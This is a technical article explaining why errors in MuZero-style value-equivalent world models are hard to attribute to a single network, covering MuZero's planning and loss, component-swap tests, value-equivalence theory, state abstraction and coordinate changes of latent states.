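# Attributing errors in value-equivalent world models such as MuZero, whose latent states have no true version to compare with

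## How MuZero plans, and why its model has no true version to swap in

MuZero is a reinforcement learning algorithm that DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, published in 2019. It picks each action by searching through possible futures, as a chess program does, but it starts without the rules. It learns a model of its environment from experience and searches inside that model. *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, 2019) showed that MuZero matched AlphaZero, an earlier DeepMind program that uses the actual rules, at Go, chess and shogi. MuZero also beat the previous best method on 42 of 57 Atari video games.

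MuZero learns a model that predicts only how much reward an action will bring, how good the resulting situation is, and which actions look worth trying there, whereas most models of an environment predict what the agent will see next. Researchers call models like MuZero's value-equivalent, because training requires them to match the environment only in rewards and values. To find which part of an agent caused a failure, an engineer would normally replace one part with a perfect version and check whether the score recovers. This test can't be applied to MuZero's model, because there is no perfect version of it to swap in.

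### States, rewards and values

Reinforcement learning describes an agent and its environment as a Markov decision process. At each time step, the environment is in a state s, the agent chooses an action a, and the environment returns a new state s′ and a numerical reward r. "Markov" means that the new state and reward depend only on the current state and action, not on earlier ones. A policy π is the agent's rule for choosing actions, and it usually gives a probability to each action in each state.

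The return is the sum of the rewards over a run, with later rewards shrunk by a discount factor γ, so that a reward k steps away counts γ^k times its size. MuZero uses γ = 0.997 for Atari. A reward 100 steps away then keeps about 74% of its weight, and one 1,000 steps away about 5%. In board games it does not discount at all. The value of a state is the return to expect from there on, and it always belongs to some policy, as the definition in He, Moerland and colleagues (2023), *What model does MuZero learn?*, makes explicit:

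$$V^{\pi}(s) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^{t} r_{t} \;\middle|\; \pi,\ s_0 = s\right]$$

A grandmaster may win from a chess position that a beginner might lose, so the value of a state means little unless we specify the policy.

The value of a state also depends on the values of the states that come after it. The Bellman update uses this. It takes any guess v at the values and replaces the entry for each state with the expected reward plus the discounted guess for the next state:

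$$v_{\text{new}}(s) = \mathbb{E}_{a \sim \pi}\left[\, r + \gamma\, v(s') \,\right]$$

Repeating the update moves the guess closer to the true values of π. The update requires only the reward for an action and the state it leads to, and a learned model can supply both.

### Three networks and a tree search

MuZero plans with three neural networks. The encoder h, which Schrittwieser and colleagues call the representation function, turns recent observations into a latent state, the array of numbers in which the agent plans. For Atari its input is the last 32 frames with the 32 actions that led to them, and its output is a 6×6 grid with 256 channels, 9,216 numbers in all. For Go the grid keeps the size of the board, 19×19. The dynamics function g takes a latent state and an action and returns a reward and the next latent state. The prediction heads f take a latent state and return a policy p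 and a value v. Writing z for a latent state, with a superscript that counts imagined steps:

$$z^0 = h(o_1,\dots,o_t), \qquad r^k, z^k = g(z^{k-1}, a^k), \qquad p^k, v^k = f(z^k)$$

Applying g again and again along a sequence of actions, with no fresh observation, is unrolling.

Before every move MuZero runs a Monte Carlo tree search, which grows a tree of possible futures one node at a time. The tree begins as a single node, the encoded present. Each simulation starts there and walks down the branches that already exist, at every node taking the action with the highest score

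$$Q(z,a) + P(z,a)\cdot\frac{\sqrt{\sum_b N(z,b)}}{1+N(z,a)}\cdot C$$

Q is the average return from earlier simulations that took the action, P is the probability the policy head gives it, N is its visit count, and C is a factor between 1.25 and 1.3 in searches of this length. An action scores high if its returns have been good, or if the policy head gives it a high probability and the search has rarely visited it. When a simulation reaches an action that has no node yet, g computes the reward and the new latent state, and f computes a policy and a value for that state. The search adds the discounted rewards along the path to the discounted value of the new node, then averages the total into the Q of every branch on the path.

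After 800 simulations in a board game, or 50 in Atari, MuZero samples a move according to how often the search visited each action at the root. The environment then returns a real observation, which MuZero encodes as the root of the next search.

Real observations therefore enter each search only at the root, and g produces every deeper latent state. AlphaZero's search has the same structure but uses the real rules to compute the next position, list the legal moves there, and recognise a finished game. MuZero uses its networks for all three. It rules out illegal moves only at the root, and its search can continue past the end of a game because training treats finished games as states that never change.

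### What the training loss compares

Training samples a stretch of recorded play, encodes the observation at its start, and unrolls g for K steps along the actions that the agent really took. Schrittwieser and colleagues used K = 5 throughout. At each step the loss compares three predictions with three targets:

$$\ell_t(\theta)=\sum_{k=0}^{K}\left[\ell^{r}(u_{t+k}, r^{k})+\ell^{v}(G_{t+k}, v^{k})+\ell^{p}(\pi_{t+k}, p^{k})\right]+c\,\|\theta\|^2$$

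Here u is the reward from the environment. The value target G is the final result in board games; in Atari it is ten steps of real reward plus the search's estimate of the value after those steps. The policy target π is the share of search visits each action received at that point in the recorded game. The last term only keeps the network weights small. Each training step adjusts h, g and f together. Board games have no reward before the end, so DeepMind dropped the reward term for them, and the dynamics function for Go learned from values and policies alone.

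No term in the loss compares a latent state with anything in the environment. The replay buffer contains the frames that followed, but they affect the loss only through the search results used to make the policy and value targets. Schrittwieser and colleagues write that the latent state "has no semantics of environment state attached to it". Training can set its 9,216 numbers to any values that make the three predictions accurate.

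### Swapping in the simulator

The component swap works well on agents whose model predicts observations. In *Learning Dynamics Models for Model Predictive Agents*, Lutter, Hasenclever and colleagues (2021) trained networks to predict the next observation of five simulated systems, from a pole on a cart to a humanoid. Their planner samples action sequences, predicts where each one leads, and concentrates further samples around the best. They tuned this planner using the simulator as its model, froze its settings, and then planned with each learned network instead. Because only the model changed and the planner had no value function, the difference in return measures the effect of the model's errors.

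On four of the five systems, the learned models scored slightly below the simulator. They failed on the humanoid, and the planned trajectories show that the planner had found actions for which the network predicted a humanoid floating in mid-air. The swap also revealed a problem that could not be seen from prediction error alone. When Lutter and colleagues trained networks to predict over increasingly long horizons, the error kept falling, but past a certain horizon the return fell too.

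A recent version of the test works on single time steps. In *Counterfactual Debugging the World Model Transfer Gap*, Li, Lee and colleagues (2026) start from a run in which a policy did worse in the real environment than in its world model. They replay the run many times, choosing at each step whether the model or the recorded reality supplies the transition, and use the resulting returns to compute how much of the gap each step accounts for. In their Pong example, random blackouts of the screen lowered the score from 21 to 15, and only two of the fifteen blacked-out steps caused the loss.

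Both tests need the model and the environment to share a state space. Li and colleagues' definition allows the two to differ only in their transitions and rewards. Their procedure must also check at each step whether the mixed run is still in the same state as the recorded one, which is meaningless if one state is a Pong frame and the other is a block of learned numbers.

MuZero fails this requirement. Its dynamics function g maps a latent state and an action to a latent state, while a Go simulator maps a board and a move to a board. If the simulator replaced g, the next step of the search would apply f to a Go board, which its heads cannot process. They take 256 channels of learned numbers per point, and the rules of Go do not determine what any of those numbers should be. The replacement fails even though the simulator is exact, because its output is of the wrong type.

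The obvious fix is to pass each simulated observation through h before it reaches the heads. In *On the Role of Planning in Model-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Hamrick, Friesen and colleagues (2020) ran trained MuZero agents with the real simulator inside the search. They must have encoded the simulator's output in some way, since the heads need latent states. The score on Ms. Pacman more than doubled at 625 simulations per move. Part of that gain may come from information in the simulator that the agent cannot see on the screen, such as when the ghosts will stop being edible. Across all the tasks, the median gain was about 2 percentage points.

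This result does not show that the learned dynamics were nearly perfect, for two reasons. First, search at test time contributed little in most of these tasks (full MuZero scored only 7.4 points above the same agents with no search), so better dynamics could not have improved the score much. Second, replacing g with the simulator followed by h changes more than the accuracy of the transitions. The heads also receive freshly encoded latent states at depths where they had always received unrolled ones, so a higher score could come from either change.

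In the original MuZero paper, Schrittwieser and colleagues compared AlphaZero, which has a perfect model of Go, with MuZero, which learns its model. They gave both agents up to ten seconds per move, about a hundred times the search used in training, and MuZero performed about as well as AlphaZero. This comparison does not isolate the effect of errors in g, as a component swap would, because DeepMind trained the two agents separately and with networks of different depth.

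### When a part has no external reference

People say "there is no ground truth" about three situations that call for different responses. In the first, nobody has a simulator, as with a robot in a stranger's kitchen. We then can't swap in a true version of any kind of model, even one that predicts camera images, and can only check the model against recorded data.

When MuZero plays Go or Atari, by contrast, a simulator exists, and the only obstacle is that its output has a different format from MuZero's latent states. Anything that can be expressed in the simulator's terms can still be checked against it.

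The problem is deeper for the policy head, because its target is the visit counts of the agent's own search, which itself uses the policy head. Even a perfect simulator couldn't supply a true version of the head's output, because the target depends on the agent. In a solved game, one could compare the head with perfect play, but that would test how well the agent plays rather than whether the head matches its target.

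| Part of MuZero | What training compares it with | Reference outside the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted reward | The reward the environment paid | Yes: run the same actions in the simulator |
| Value head | The final result, or ten real rewards plus a search estimate | Yes, once one fixes a policy and plays it out |
| End of the game, inside the tree | Unchanging predictions after the end | Yes: the simulator reports it |
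| Legal moves, inside the tree | Only the search's visit counts | Yes: the simulator lists them |
| Policy head | Visit counts from the agent's own search | No |
| Latent state, from h or from g | Nothing | No |

The return of the whole agent also has an external reference, since it is a sum of real rewards. But in Atari, the value head's training target includes an estimate by the agent, so the head can fit its target closely and still be wrong about the environment.

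### Relatives with other losses

Several later agents resemble MuZero but train on a different loss, and the loss determines which tests make sense for them. The closest to MuZero is EfficientZero, which Ye, Liu and colleagues (2021) designed in *Mastering Atari Games with Limited Data* to learn an Atari game from two hours of play. They found that rewards, values and policies carry too little information to train g on so little data, so they added a consistency loss that pulls each unrolled latent state toward the encoding of the frame that actually followed. They also replaced the reward at each step with the sum of rewards along the path, because one can foresee that a Pong player will miss the ball without knowing in which frame. A third change corrects value targets that come from outdated play.

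TD-MPC2, by Hansen, Su and Wang (2023), *TD-MPC2*, controls simulated robots with continuous movements. Leaving out the weights on its terms, its model loss at each step is

$$\|z' - \mathrm{sg}(h(s'))\|^2 + \text{reward error} + \text{value error}$$

where z′ is the predicted latent state, h(s′) the encoding of the observation that really came next, and sg an instruction not to adjust h through this term. The policy network trains separately, by maximising the predicted value. In place of a tree search, the planner samples whole action sequences and refines the best ones.

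In both agents, then, the loss does set a target for each unrolled latent state, but the agent's own encoder produces that target. Neither agent reconstructs observations.

Two other families also plan or learn in a latent space, but they don't aim for value equivalence. Dreamer trains its latent states like an autoencoder's, so that a decoder can rebuild the observation from them, as *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (2023) describes for the third version. *MuDreamer* (2024), which presents a variant without reconstruction, explains that reconstruction forces all information about the observation to pass through the latent state. A Dreamer model that made no errors would also get the values right, but an imperfect one may use capacity on details of the observation that don't affect them. The decoder makes debugging much easier, because one can turn an imagined latent state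 into a picture and compare it with the simulator's frame.

Joint-embedding predictive architectures (JEPAs) have no decoder and, in their pure form, don't model reward. *LeWorldModel* (Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues, 2026) is trained with a two-term loss. One term is the squared error between the predicted and actual encodings of the next frame. The other keeps the encodings spread out, since otherwise the encoder could map every frame to the same point and predict perfectly. The planner then searches for actions whose predicted outcome is close to the encoding of a goal image.

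Swapping in encoded real frames is much better justified in LeWorldModel than in MuZero, because LeWorldModel's predictor is trained to output exactly those encodings. *IMWM* (Gao, Han and colleagues, 2026) reports the results of this swap with the encoder, cost function and search budget unchanged. Success rose from 66.2% to 76.8% on a cube-pushing task but fell from 87.7% to 85.5% on a task of moving between two rooms. In 213 of the 226 episodes that still failed, the planner had not sampled any action sequence that reached the goal at either of its logged planning steps, so most of the remaining failures on these two tasks came from the search.

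When an agent learns values, a good score does not show that its dynamics are accurate. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider (2026), in *Understanding the Limits of Latent World Models*, trained TD-MPC2 from pixels on two simple balancing tasks. It scored well although its unrolled latent states were almost unrelated to the encoded real ones. When they removed the reward, value and policy heads and planned on the frozen dynamics alone, the score dropped sharply. They conclude that the heads had been compensating for errors in the dynamics. Planning without a value head also requires longer unrolls, so some of the drop may have occurred because the same dynamics had a harder task.

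If one part of an agent can mask another part's errors, and the part most in question has no true version to compare it with, which claims of the form "this part caused the failure" can we still test?

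## Value equivalence: which models count as correct

To attribute a failure to an error in the dynamics function, we need to know what counts as an error. MuZero never predicts states of the environment, so we can't define an error as a wrong prediction of the next state. In *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020) proposed a criterion that suits such models. They count a model as correct if the planner's calculations give the same results with the model as they would with the real environment.

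### The definition, and a model that is both right and wrong

A model consists of a reward r̃ and transition probabilities p̃ for every state and action. Write 𝒯_π v for the Bellman update of a function v under a policy π when the environment supplies the rewards and transitions, and put a tilde over 𝒯 when the model supplies them. Now choose a set of policies Π and a set 𝒱 of functions that assign a number to every state. The model is value equivalent to the environment for Π and 𝒱 if

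$$\tilde{\mathcal{T}}_\pi v = \mathcal{T}_\pi v \quad \text{for every } \pi \in \Pi \text{ and every } v \in \mathcal{V}$$

𝒱 can include functions that aren't the true value of any policy, such as the unfinished value estimates that a planner also applies its model to.

Under this definition, a model can count as correct even if it predicts a next state that never occurs. Suppose the discount is 0.9, the reward is zero, and an action taken in state A leads to B or C with equal probability. If the function v assigns 10 to B and 0 to C, the environment's update for A is 0.9 × (0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0) = 4.5. Suppose a learned model instead always predicts D, a state that never follows A in the environment and to which v assigns 5. The model's update is also 0.9 × 5 = 4.5, so it has no error with respect to v.

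The equivalence fails for a function w that agrees with v on B and C but assigns only 2 to D. The environment's update is still 4.5, but the model's is now 1.8, even though neither the model nor the environment has changed. The two updates agree exactly when the function's value at D is halfway between its values at B and C.

The choice of policies matters just as much. If no policy in Π ever takes this action in A, the model can predict anything for it. Errors on different actions can also cancel. Suppose going left from A leads to B and going right leads to C, but the model has the two swapped. A policy that picks a direction by coin flip gets the same update from the model as from the environment, so the model is value equivalent for this policy and every possible function. A planner that used the model to choose a direction would still choose the wrong one.

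So a transition is right or wrong only relative to Π and 𝒱, and "the dynamics are wrong" is incomplete unless we specify both. "The model's update for A is too low by 2.7 under this policy and the function w" is complete, and we can check it.

### When only the true model is left

Adding policies to Π or functions to 𝒱 can only remove models from the class of value-equivalent models. The true model always stays in the class, provided the agent can represent it. If Π contains all policies and 𝒱 all functions, the true model is the only one left.

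Much smaller sets are enough to get there. Grimm and colleagues assumed known rewards and finitely many states and actions, and measured how many free parameters the transition probabilities keep once a model has to match m independent policies on k independent functions:

$$\text{free parameters} \le |S|\,\big(|S||A| - mk\big)$$

With 100 states and 4 actions, the transition probabilities have 39,600 free parameters. Matching ten functions under four policies, one for each action, leaves up to 36,000. Matching a hundred functions under a single policy leaves up to 30,000, because a single policy constrains only a mixture of the actions' effects. Bringing the number to zero takes all four policies and a hundred functions. An Atari game has far more states than any agent has functions to train on, so the class of value-equivalent models stays very large.

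Grimm and colleagues also sketched what Π and 𝒱 are for MuZero, "with some abuse of notation". In their sketch, Π contains action sequences sampled from the agent's own policy, and 𝒱 contains the components of its value and policy predictions. Both sets change as the agent learns, so a model that is value equivalent early in training may not be later.

Value equivalence deliberately leaves a model free to be wrong about things the planner doesn't use. Grimm and colleagues limited how complex a model could be and compared two ways of training it on the same random experience. Maximum likelihood training makes the observed transitions as probable as possible, while value-equivalent training minimises the error in the Bellman updates. On a four-room maze and a ball-catching game, the value-equivalent models led to better policies at every size. The advantage was greatest for the models with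 the least capacity, which did better by using it for what affected planning. A mispredicted transition in such a model may therefore be a fault, or it may be a result of using the model's limited capacity to be accurate elsewhere.

### Proper value equivalence

A planner looks several steps ahead, and one may care only about the result at the end. Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2021), in *Proper Value Equivalence*, therefore compared the model and the environment after k updates in a row:

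$$\mathcal{M}^k(\Pi,\mathcal{V}) = \{\tilde{m} : \tilde{\mathcal{T}}_\pi^k v = \mathcal{T}_\pi^k v \;\text{ for every } \pi\in\Pi,\ v\in\mathcal{V}\}$$

A model in this class may be wrong before step k if its errors cancel by then. If the environment's updates never lead outside 𝒱, the class for k lies inside the class for K whenever k divides K. For example, a model that is right after two updates is also right after four or six, since one can apply the two-step result repeatedly. It may still be wrong after three, so a longer horizon does not always make the test looser.

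As k grows, the updates converge to the value of the policy, whatever function one started with. In the limit, 𝒱 drops out of the definition and only the policies remain:

$$\mathcal{M}^\infty(\Pi) = \{\tilde{m} : \tilde{v}_\pi = v_\pi \;\text{ for every } \pi\in\Pi\}$$

Grimm and colleagues call a model proper value equivalent if it gives every policy in Π its true value from every state. To test this, it is enough to check, for each policy, that one update under the model leaves that policy's own true value function unchanged.

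The model that predicts D can pass this test. If B, C and D are worth 10, 0 and 5 whatever the agent does there, then every policy has the same value at A in the model as in the environment. The model is then properly equivalent for all policies, even though its single update for w is wrong. But if some policy plays badly from D and earns only 2 there, then w is the value function of a policy, and the model fails the test.

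Proper equivalence ignores more of the environment than the one-step version does. If part of the state, such as the background of an image, has no effect on any policy's value, that part can have any dynamics in a proper model. Grimm and colleagues drew one proper model at random for the four-room maze and ran the maze's optimal policy in it. The simulated agent often moved diagonally, which the real maze forbids. A transition-by-transition check would have found many errors in this model, even though every policy had the correct value in it.

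A model that agrees with the environment on the value of every policy is sufficient for planning, because both rank the policies in the same order and the best policy in the model is therefore also the best in the environment. Agreement on the deterministic policies, which always take the same action in a given state, is enough. Without further knowledge of the environment or the agent, no larger class of models guarantees an optimal policy. If Π leaves out a deterministic policy, that policy might be the only optimal one, and the model could undervalue it and lead the planner to choose another.

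| What the model must match | Models that qualify | Is the model's best policy optimal in reality? |
|---|---|---|
| One update, for all policies and all functions | Only the true model | Yes |
| The values of all policies | Usually several | Yes |
| The values of all deterministic policies | The same models, sometimes more | Yes |
| The values of one policy | More still | Not guaranteed |

MuZero belongs in the last row of the table at best. Grimm and colleagues argued, using a simplified version of the algorithm, that MuZero's training loss limits the proper-equivalence error only for the agent's current policy. But search is meant to find a better policy, so the model has to be accurate for other policies too. They therefore stored past versions of the policy with their value functions and trained the model on those as well, which raised the median score over 57 Atari games by a small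 but significant amount.

The guarantee also assumes a planner that solves the model completely. MuZero's search stops after a limited number of simulations and uses the value head to estimate the return beyond the states it has searched. If the value head assigns 2 to D, where the true value is 5, a search through a properly equivalent model will compute 1.8 for A.

### Models that are nearly equivalent

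No trained network satisfies these equations exactly. Grimm, Barreto and Singh (2022), in *Approximate Value Equivalence*, replaced each equality with a tolerance ε, so that a model qualifies if its k-step update is never off by more than ε in any state. They also allowed for an agent that knows the policies' value functions only to within an error ε_v. If the model meets the tolerance for all policies on these estimated functions, then following its best policy instead of the truly optimal one costs at most

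$$\frac{2\,(\varepsilon + 2\gamma^k \varepsilon_v)}{1-\gamma^k}$$

With a discount of 0.9 and k = 1, the bound is 20ε + 36ε_v. If both errors are 0.1, it allows a loss of up to 5.6, on a scale where B is worth 10 and C is worth 0. The bound is weaker at MuZero's Atari discount of 0.997, where it multiplies ε by about 134 even with k = 5. A small update error therefore doesn't rule out a bad policy. The bound also adds the model's error to the error in the value estimates, so we can't tell from a poor return which of them was large.

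Training a model to match more functions can make it worse for planning. Grimm and colleagues trained limited-capacity models of the four-room maze to match varying numbers of randomly generated functions. Some of the smallest models gave better plans when trained on fewer functions, because they could match those few more closely.

The idea of judging a model by its effect on values is older than the term value equivalence. Farahmand, Barreto and Nikovski (2017), in *Value-Aware Loss Function for Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, called it "an overkill" to fit the full distribution of next states when the planner needs only expected values. Their loss takes the true and predicted distributions of the next state, computes the expected value under each, and squares the difference. Since nobody knows the right value function in advance, the loss uses whichever function in a chosen set ℱ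 makes the difference largest:

$$\sup_{V\in\mathcal{F}}\left|\sum_{s'}\big[p(s'|s,a)-\tilde{p}(s'|s,a)\big]\,V(s')\right|^2$$

The model that predicts D has a loss of 0 if ℱ contains only v, and (5 − 2)² = 9 if ℱ also contains w. Under maximum likelihood, its loss would be infinite in either case, because it assigns zero probability to B and C, which do occur.

In the extreme case where ℱ contains only constant functions, every model has zero loss, however wrong its transitions (Farahmand, 2018, *Iterative Value-Aware Model Learning*). Finding the worst function in a large set is hard, so Farahmand replaced it with the planner's current value estimate and refitted the model each time the estimate changed. How good a model is judged to be then depends on the current estimate. The D model would be perfect while the estimate resembled v and poor once it resembled w.

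The size of a prediction error is also a poor guide to how much harm it does. According to a summary of *Value Gradient weighted Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, a wrong prediction does no harm if the predicted state has the right value, but a slight error can do a lot of harm where values change sharply between states. For example, a one-centimetre error in a robot's predicted position near the edge of a table may matter more than a one-metre error in the middle of the floor.

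### From environment states to latent states

All these definitions use the same set of states for the model and the environment. We could compare two updates for A because A existed in both. MuZero's model does not contain A, only the latent state that the encoder produces when the agent observes A. Grimm and colleagues acknowledged in 2020 that they assumed "a well-defined notion of state", and they left open whether training for value equivalence could also produce a suitable representation. Their 2021 theory of proper equivalence also takes the representation as given. To apply either theory to MuZero, we need a mapping from the environment's states to MuZero's latent states.

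The theory of state abstraction studies such mappings. An abstraction φ maps each environment state to an abstract state, and many environment states may map to the same one. *Towards a Unified Theory of State Abstraction for MDPs* (Li, Walsh and Littman, 2006) sorts earlier methods into five types according to what two states must have in common for an agent to treat them as one. *Transferring State Abstractions Between MDPs*, by the same three researchers, summarises the types and what each one preserves.

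| Type | What merged states must share | Is the best abstract policy optimal in the environment? |
|---|---|---|
| φ_model | Rewards and transitions for one step | Yes |
| φ_Qπ | The value of each action, under every policy | Yes |
| φ_Q* | The value of each action, under optimal play | Yes |
| φ_a* | The best action and its value | Yes |
| φ_π* | The best action | Not always |

Walsh and colleagues illustrate these abstractions with a grid world whose state consists of a position (X, Y), a colour and a counter. φ_Q* keeps the position and the colour, because the colour affects the cost of one action, which is never optimal. φ_a* drops the colour as well, and an agent can still act optimally without it. φ_π* keeps only X, and planning on X alone gives a suboptimal policy.

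Two of these types, φ_Qπ and φ_Q*, are forms of Q-irrelevance, where Q stands for the value of taking an action in a state. They are the natural fit for an encoder trained on values. *Bridging State and History Representations* (2024) notes that Q*-irrelevance can arise as a by-product when an agent trains its encoder through a value function. If the encoder h takes the role of φ, we can restate value equivalence for MuZero. Let u be any function of latent states, such as the value head. The model is correct for π and u if, for every real state s,

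$$\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi}\big[\tilde{r} + \gamma\,u(g(h(s),a))\big] = \mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi,\; s'\sim p}\big[r + \gamma\,u(h(s'))\big]$$

On the left, the agent encodes the real state and imagines one step. On the right, the environment takes the step and the agent encodes the result. Both sides are numbers, so we can compare them even if the two latent states look nothing alike. But the encoder appears on both sides, so anyone who claims that MuZero's dynamics are wrong has to specify the encoder as well as the policies and the functions.

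Q-irrelevance doesn't provide true dynamics for the latent states, though. Suppose one state gives a reward of 4.5 and ends the game, while another gives no reward and leads to a state worth 5. With a discount of 0.9, both are worth 4.5. If each has only one available action, a φ_Q* abstraction may merge them. The merged state then has no correct next reward or successor, only an average that depends on how often the agent visits each original state. The φ_model type excludes this case because it merges only states that behave alike over the next step. MuZero falls in between. For it to fit its targets exactly, two states that share a latent state must have the same rewards, values and search policies over the five steps that training unrolls, but nothing else about their futures has to match.

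### Enough tasks restore a true counterpart

Many models are value-equivalent because a planner with one reward function applies its model to few functions. An agent that must succeed at many different tasks can tolerate fewer errors in its model. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that if an agent is good enough at enough goals, its behaviour alone determines the environment's transition probabilities.

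Their agent receives a goal together with the history so far and chooses an action. A goal is a sequence of up to n sub-goals, such as reaching one state and then another, or a choice between several such sequences. For every goal, the agent's chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times the best achievable chance. An observer who can query the agent's policy can then construct an estimate p̂ of each transition probability p that satisfies

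$$|\hat{p} - p| \le \sqrt{\frac{2p(1-p)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

The procedure offers the agent two incompatible goals and observes which one it starts to pursue. A competent agent pursues the one it is more likely to achieve, so its choice gives information about the probabilities. For instance, the two goals might be for an action to lead to B at most three times in ten attempts, or more than three times. Raising the threshold until the agent switches goals gives an estimate of how likely B is.

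For an agent that handles goals of depth 50 with δ = 0.04, the estimate for a transition with probability 0.5 is accurate to about 0.10. In the earlier example, such an agent's policy must therefore encode a probability between about 0.4 and 0.6 for moving from A to B and zero for moving from A to D, so a model that always predicts D would no longer be acceptable.

The proof needs strong assumptions:

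- The environment has finitely many states and at least two actions, and its transition probabilities never change.
- Every state can reach every other state.
- The agent observes the full state and follows a deterministic policy.
- Its success rate holds for goals more than one step deep.

The last condition is essential. Richens and colleagues also proved that an agent optimal only at goals for the next step need not encode anything about the transition probabilities. The requirement of uniform success seems to matter less in practice. Richens and colleagues trained agents in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions, and every agent failed completely at some goals. A simplified version of the procedure still recovered the transitions with a low average error, which shrank as the agents learned to handle deeper goals.

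Two papers relax the assumptions further. Agents are better at some goals than at others, so *World Models in Pieces* (2026) constructs sets of goals whose best achievable success rate depends on just one transition probability. Good performance on a set is then evidence only that the agent models that transition accurately. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the result to partially observed and stochastic settings.

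None of this shows that an agent plans with the model that an observer can extract. Richens and colleagues point out that their theorem concerns what a policy encodes, and that their procedure recovers the environment's dynamics rather than the agent's beliefs about them. They also describe a variant that uses the same queries but assumes that the agent acts almost optimally according to its own model, rather than in reality. This variant recovers the agent's model, expressed in the environment's states. For MuZero, it would provide what is missing, a version of the learned dynamics that one could compare with the simulator. But the queries require an agent that accepts many different goals, and a trained MuZero agent pursues only the reward of its own game.

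## Why an error in the latent space has no unique owner

Suppose a MuZero agent imagines three moves, and the same three moves are then played in the environment. The encoder turns the real outcome into one latent state, while the dynamics function g has predicted another. The distance between the two states cannot by itself be taken as an error in g, because one can rewrite the agent's networks to make this distance ten times larger or smaller without changing any move the agent plays. When the agent's value estimate is wrong, retraining any of several networks may correct it.

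### Training and play constrain only combinations of networks

MuZero's training loss and its search use latent states only through the predicted rewards, values and policies. Write g_z for the latent state that g returns, g_r for the reward, and f_v for the value head:

$$v^0 = f_v(h(o)), \qquad v^k = f_v\big(g_z(\dots g_z(h(o),a^1)\dots,a^k)\big), \qquad r^k = g_r(z^{k-1},a^k)$$

Each of these numbers is a composite, the result of applying several networks in a row. Two agents with the same composites make the same moves, given the same random numbers, so they collect the same data and receive the same training targets. Their losses can differ only in the penalty on the size of the weights.

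Sevetlidis (2026), in *A Fiber Criterion for Representation Identifiability in Supervised Learning*, states the general rule for a predictor made of a representation and a head. The predictions determine a property of the representation only if that property is the same for every permitted pair of representation and head that gives those predictions. They don't determine how compressed the representation is, because adding useless information to it leaves the predictions unchanged if the head doesn't use it. MuZero has a third network and applies its heads at several depths, but the same reasoning holds. The agent's behaviour establishes a claim about g alone only if the claim is true for every set of networks with the same composites.

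### Changing the coordinates

Take any invertible map φ from the latent space to itself. Build a second agent whose encoder applies φ to its output, and whose other networks undo φ before doing their usual work:

$$h'(o) = \varphi(h(o)), \qquad f'(z) = f(\varphi^{-1}(z))$$

$$g'_z(z,a) = \varphi\big(g_z(\varphi^{-1}(z),a)\big), \qquad g'_r(z,a) = g_r(\varphi^{-1}(z),a)$$

At the root, the new latent state is the old one with φ applied:

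$$z'^0 = \varphi(h(o)) = \varphi(z^0)$$

Now suppose that this relation holds after k − 1 steps, so that z′ᵏ⁻¹ = φ(zᵏ⁻¹). The next reward, latent state, policy and value are then

$$r'^k = g_r\big(\varphi^{-1}(\varphi(z^{k-1})),a^k\big) = r^k$$

$$z'^k = \varphi\big(g_z(\varphi^{-1}(\varphi(z^{k-1})),a^k)\big) = \varphi(z^k)$$

$$(p'^k, v'^k) = f\big(\varphi^{-1}(\varphi(z^k))\big) = (p^k, v^k)$$

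The relation therefore holds at every depth by induction, so every prediction is unchanged for every action sequence, including sequences the agent has never tried. *Structural-Test Geometry as an Inductive Bias for Partially Observable World Models* (Zhou, 2026) proves the linear case for a planner that samples and refines action sequences. In that case, the planner's choices are also identical.

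The latent error does change. Suppose a latent state has just two coordinates, and the value head reads 9 from the re-encoded state and 8 from the unrolled one. Stretching or shrinking the first coordinate gives three agents that behave identically:

| First coordinate | Re-encoded state | Unrolled state | Latent error | Error divided by re-encoded norm | Value gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | (3, 4) | (4, 4) | 1 | 20% | 1 |
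| Multiplied by 10 | (30, 4) | (40, 4) | 10 | 33% | 1 |
| Divided by 10 | (0.3, 4) | (0.4, 4) | 0.1 | 2.5% | 1 |

Dividing the error by the norm doesn't help, because φ changes the two by different factors. Changing coordinates can also reverse which of two errors is larger. An unrolled state at (3, 4.5) has half the error of the one at (4, 4) in the original coordinates, but five times its error after the first coordinate is divided by 10.

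A change of coordinates φ can change any nonzero latent error, but a zero error stays zero because φ maps equal states to equal states. The value gap stays the same in all coordinates, since f′(φ(z)) = f(z).

This derivation applies to a finished agent, but coordinates can still affect what an agent learns. In one experiment, Zhou used a simulator to measure how differently pairs of histories respond to a set of tests, and trained world models on these distances in two ways. In one, a separate decoder took two latent states and predicted the distance between their histories. In the other, the distance between the latent states had to match the measured distance. On a grid world, the decoder's predictions correlated at 0.91 with the measured distances. But when the goal was in a location absent from training, the agents trained with the decoder succeeded in 51% of episodes, against 80% for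 the agents with matched latent distances. Some coordinates are therefore easier to learn in than others, but behaviour alone doesn't make any of them correct.

### Who owns a shortfall of 2?

The value gap doesn't depend on coordinates, but it still doesn't single out a network. Suppose the true return from the state three moves ahead is 10. The value head reads 9 from the re-encoded state and 8 from the unrolled one, as in the table. The shortfall of 2 splits into two parts:

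$$\underbrace{10-8}_{\text{total shortfall}} = \underbrace{(10-9)}_{\text{present at the encoded state}} + \underbrace{(9-8)}_{\text{added by unrolling}}$$

The unit of error already present at the encoded state may arise because the encoder discarded relevant information or because the value head assigns the wrong value to a good latent state.

Several changes would remove the one-unit error that unrolling adds. Retraining g with the head fixed could make the head output 9 for the unrolled state. Retraining the head with g fixed could do the same, provided the head still outputs 9 for the re-encoded state. Retraining the encoder is also an option, since unrolling starts from its output. All of these changes correct the same number, so attributing the error to g or to the head is a choice about what to hold fixed.

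Sometimes changing the head can't repair the error. If the unrolled state coincides with the encoding of a different position whose true value is 8, the head must still output 8 there. If the encoder is also held fixed, only g can change. But this argument for blaming g relies on the encoder's outputs as a reference.

Closing the value gap doesn't necessarily make the prediction right. Retraining g until the head outputs 9 closes the gap but leaves the prediction 1 below the true value of 10. If g instead produces a state for which the head outputs 10, the prediction is correct even though the value gap is still 1, because the error in the head and the difference between the latent states cancel.

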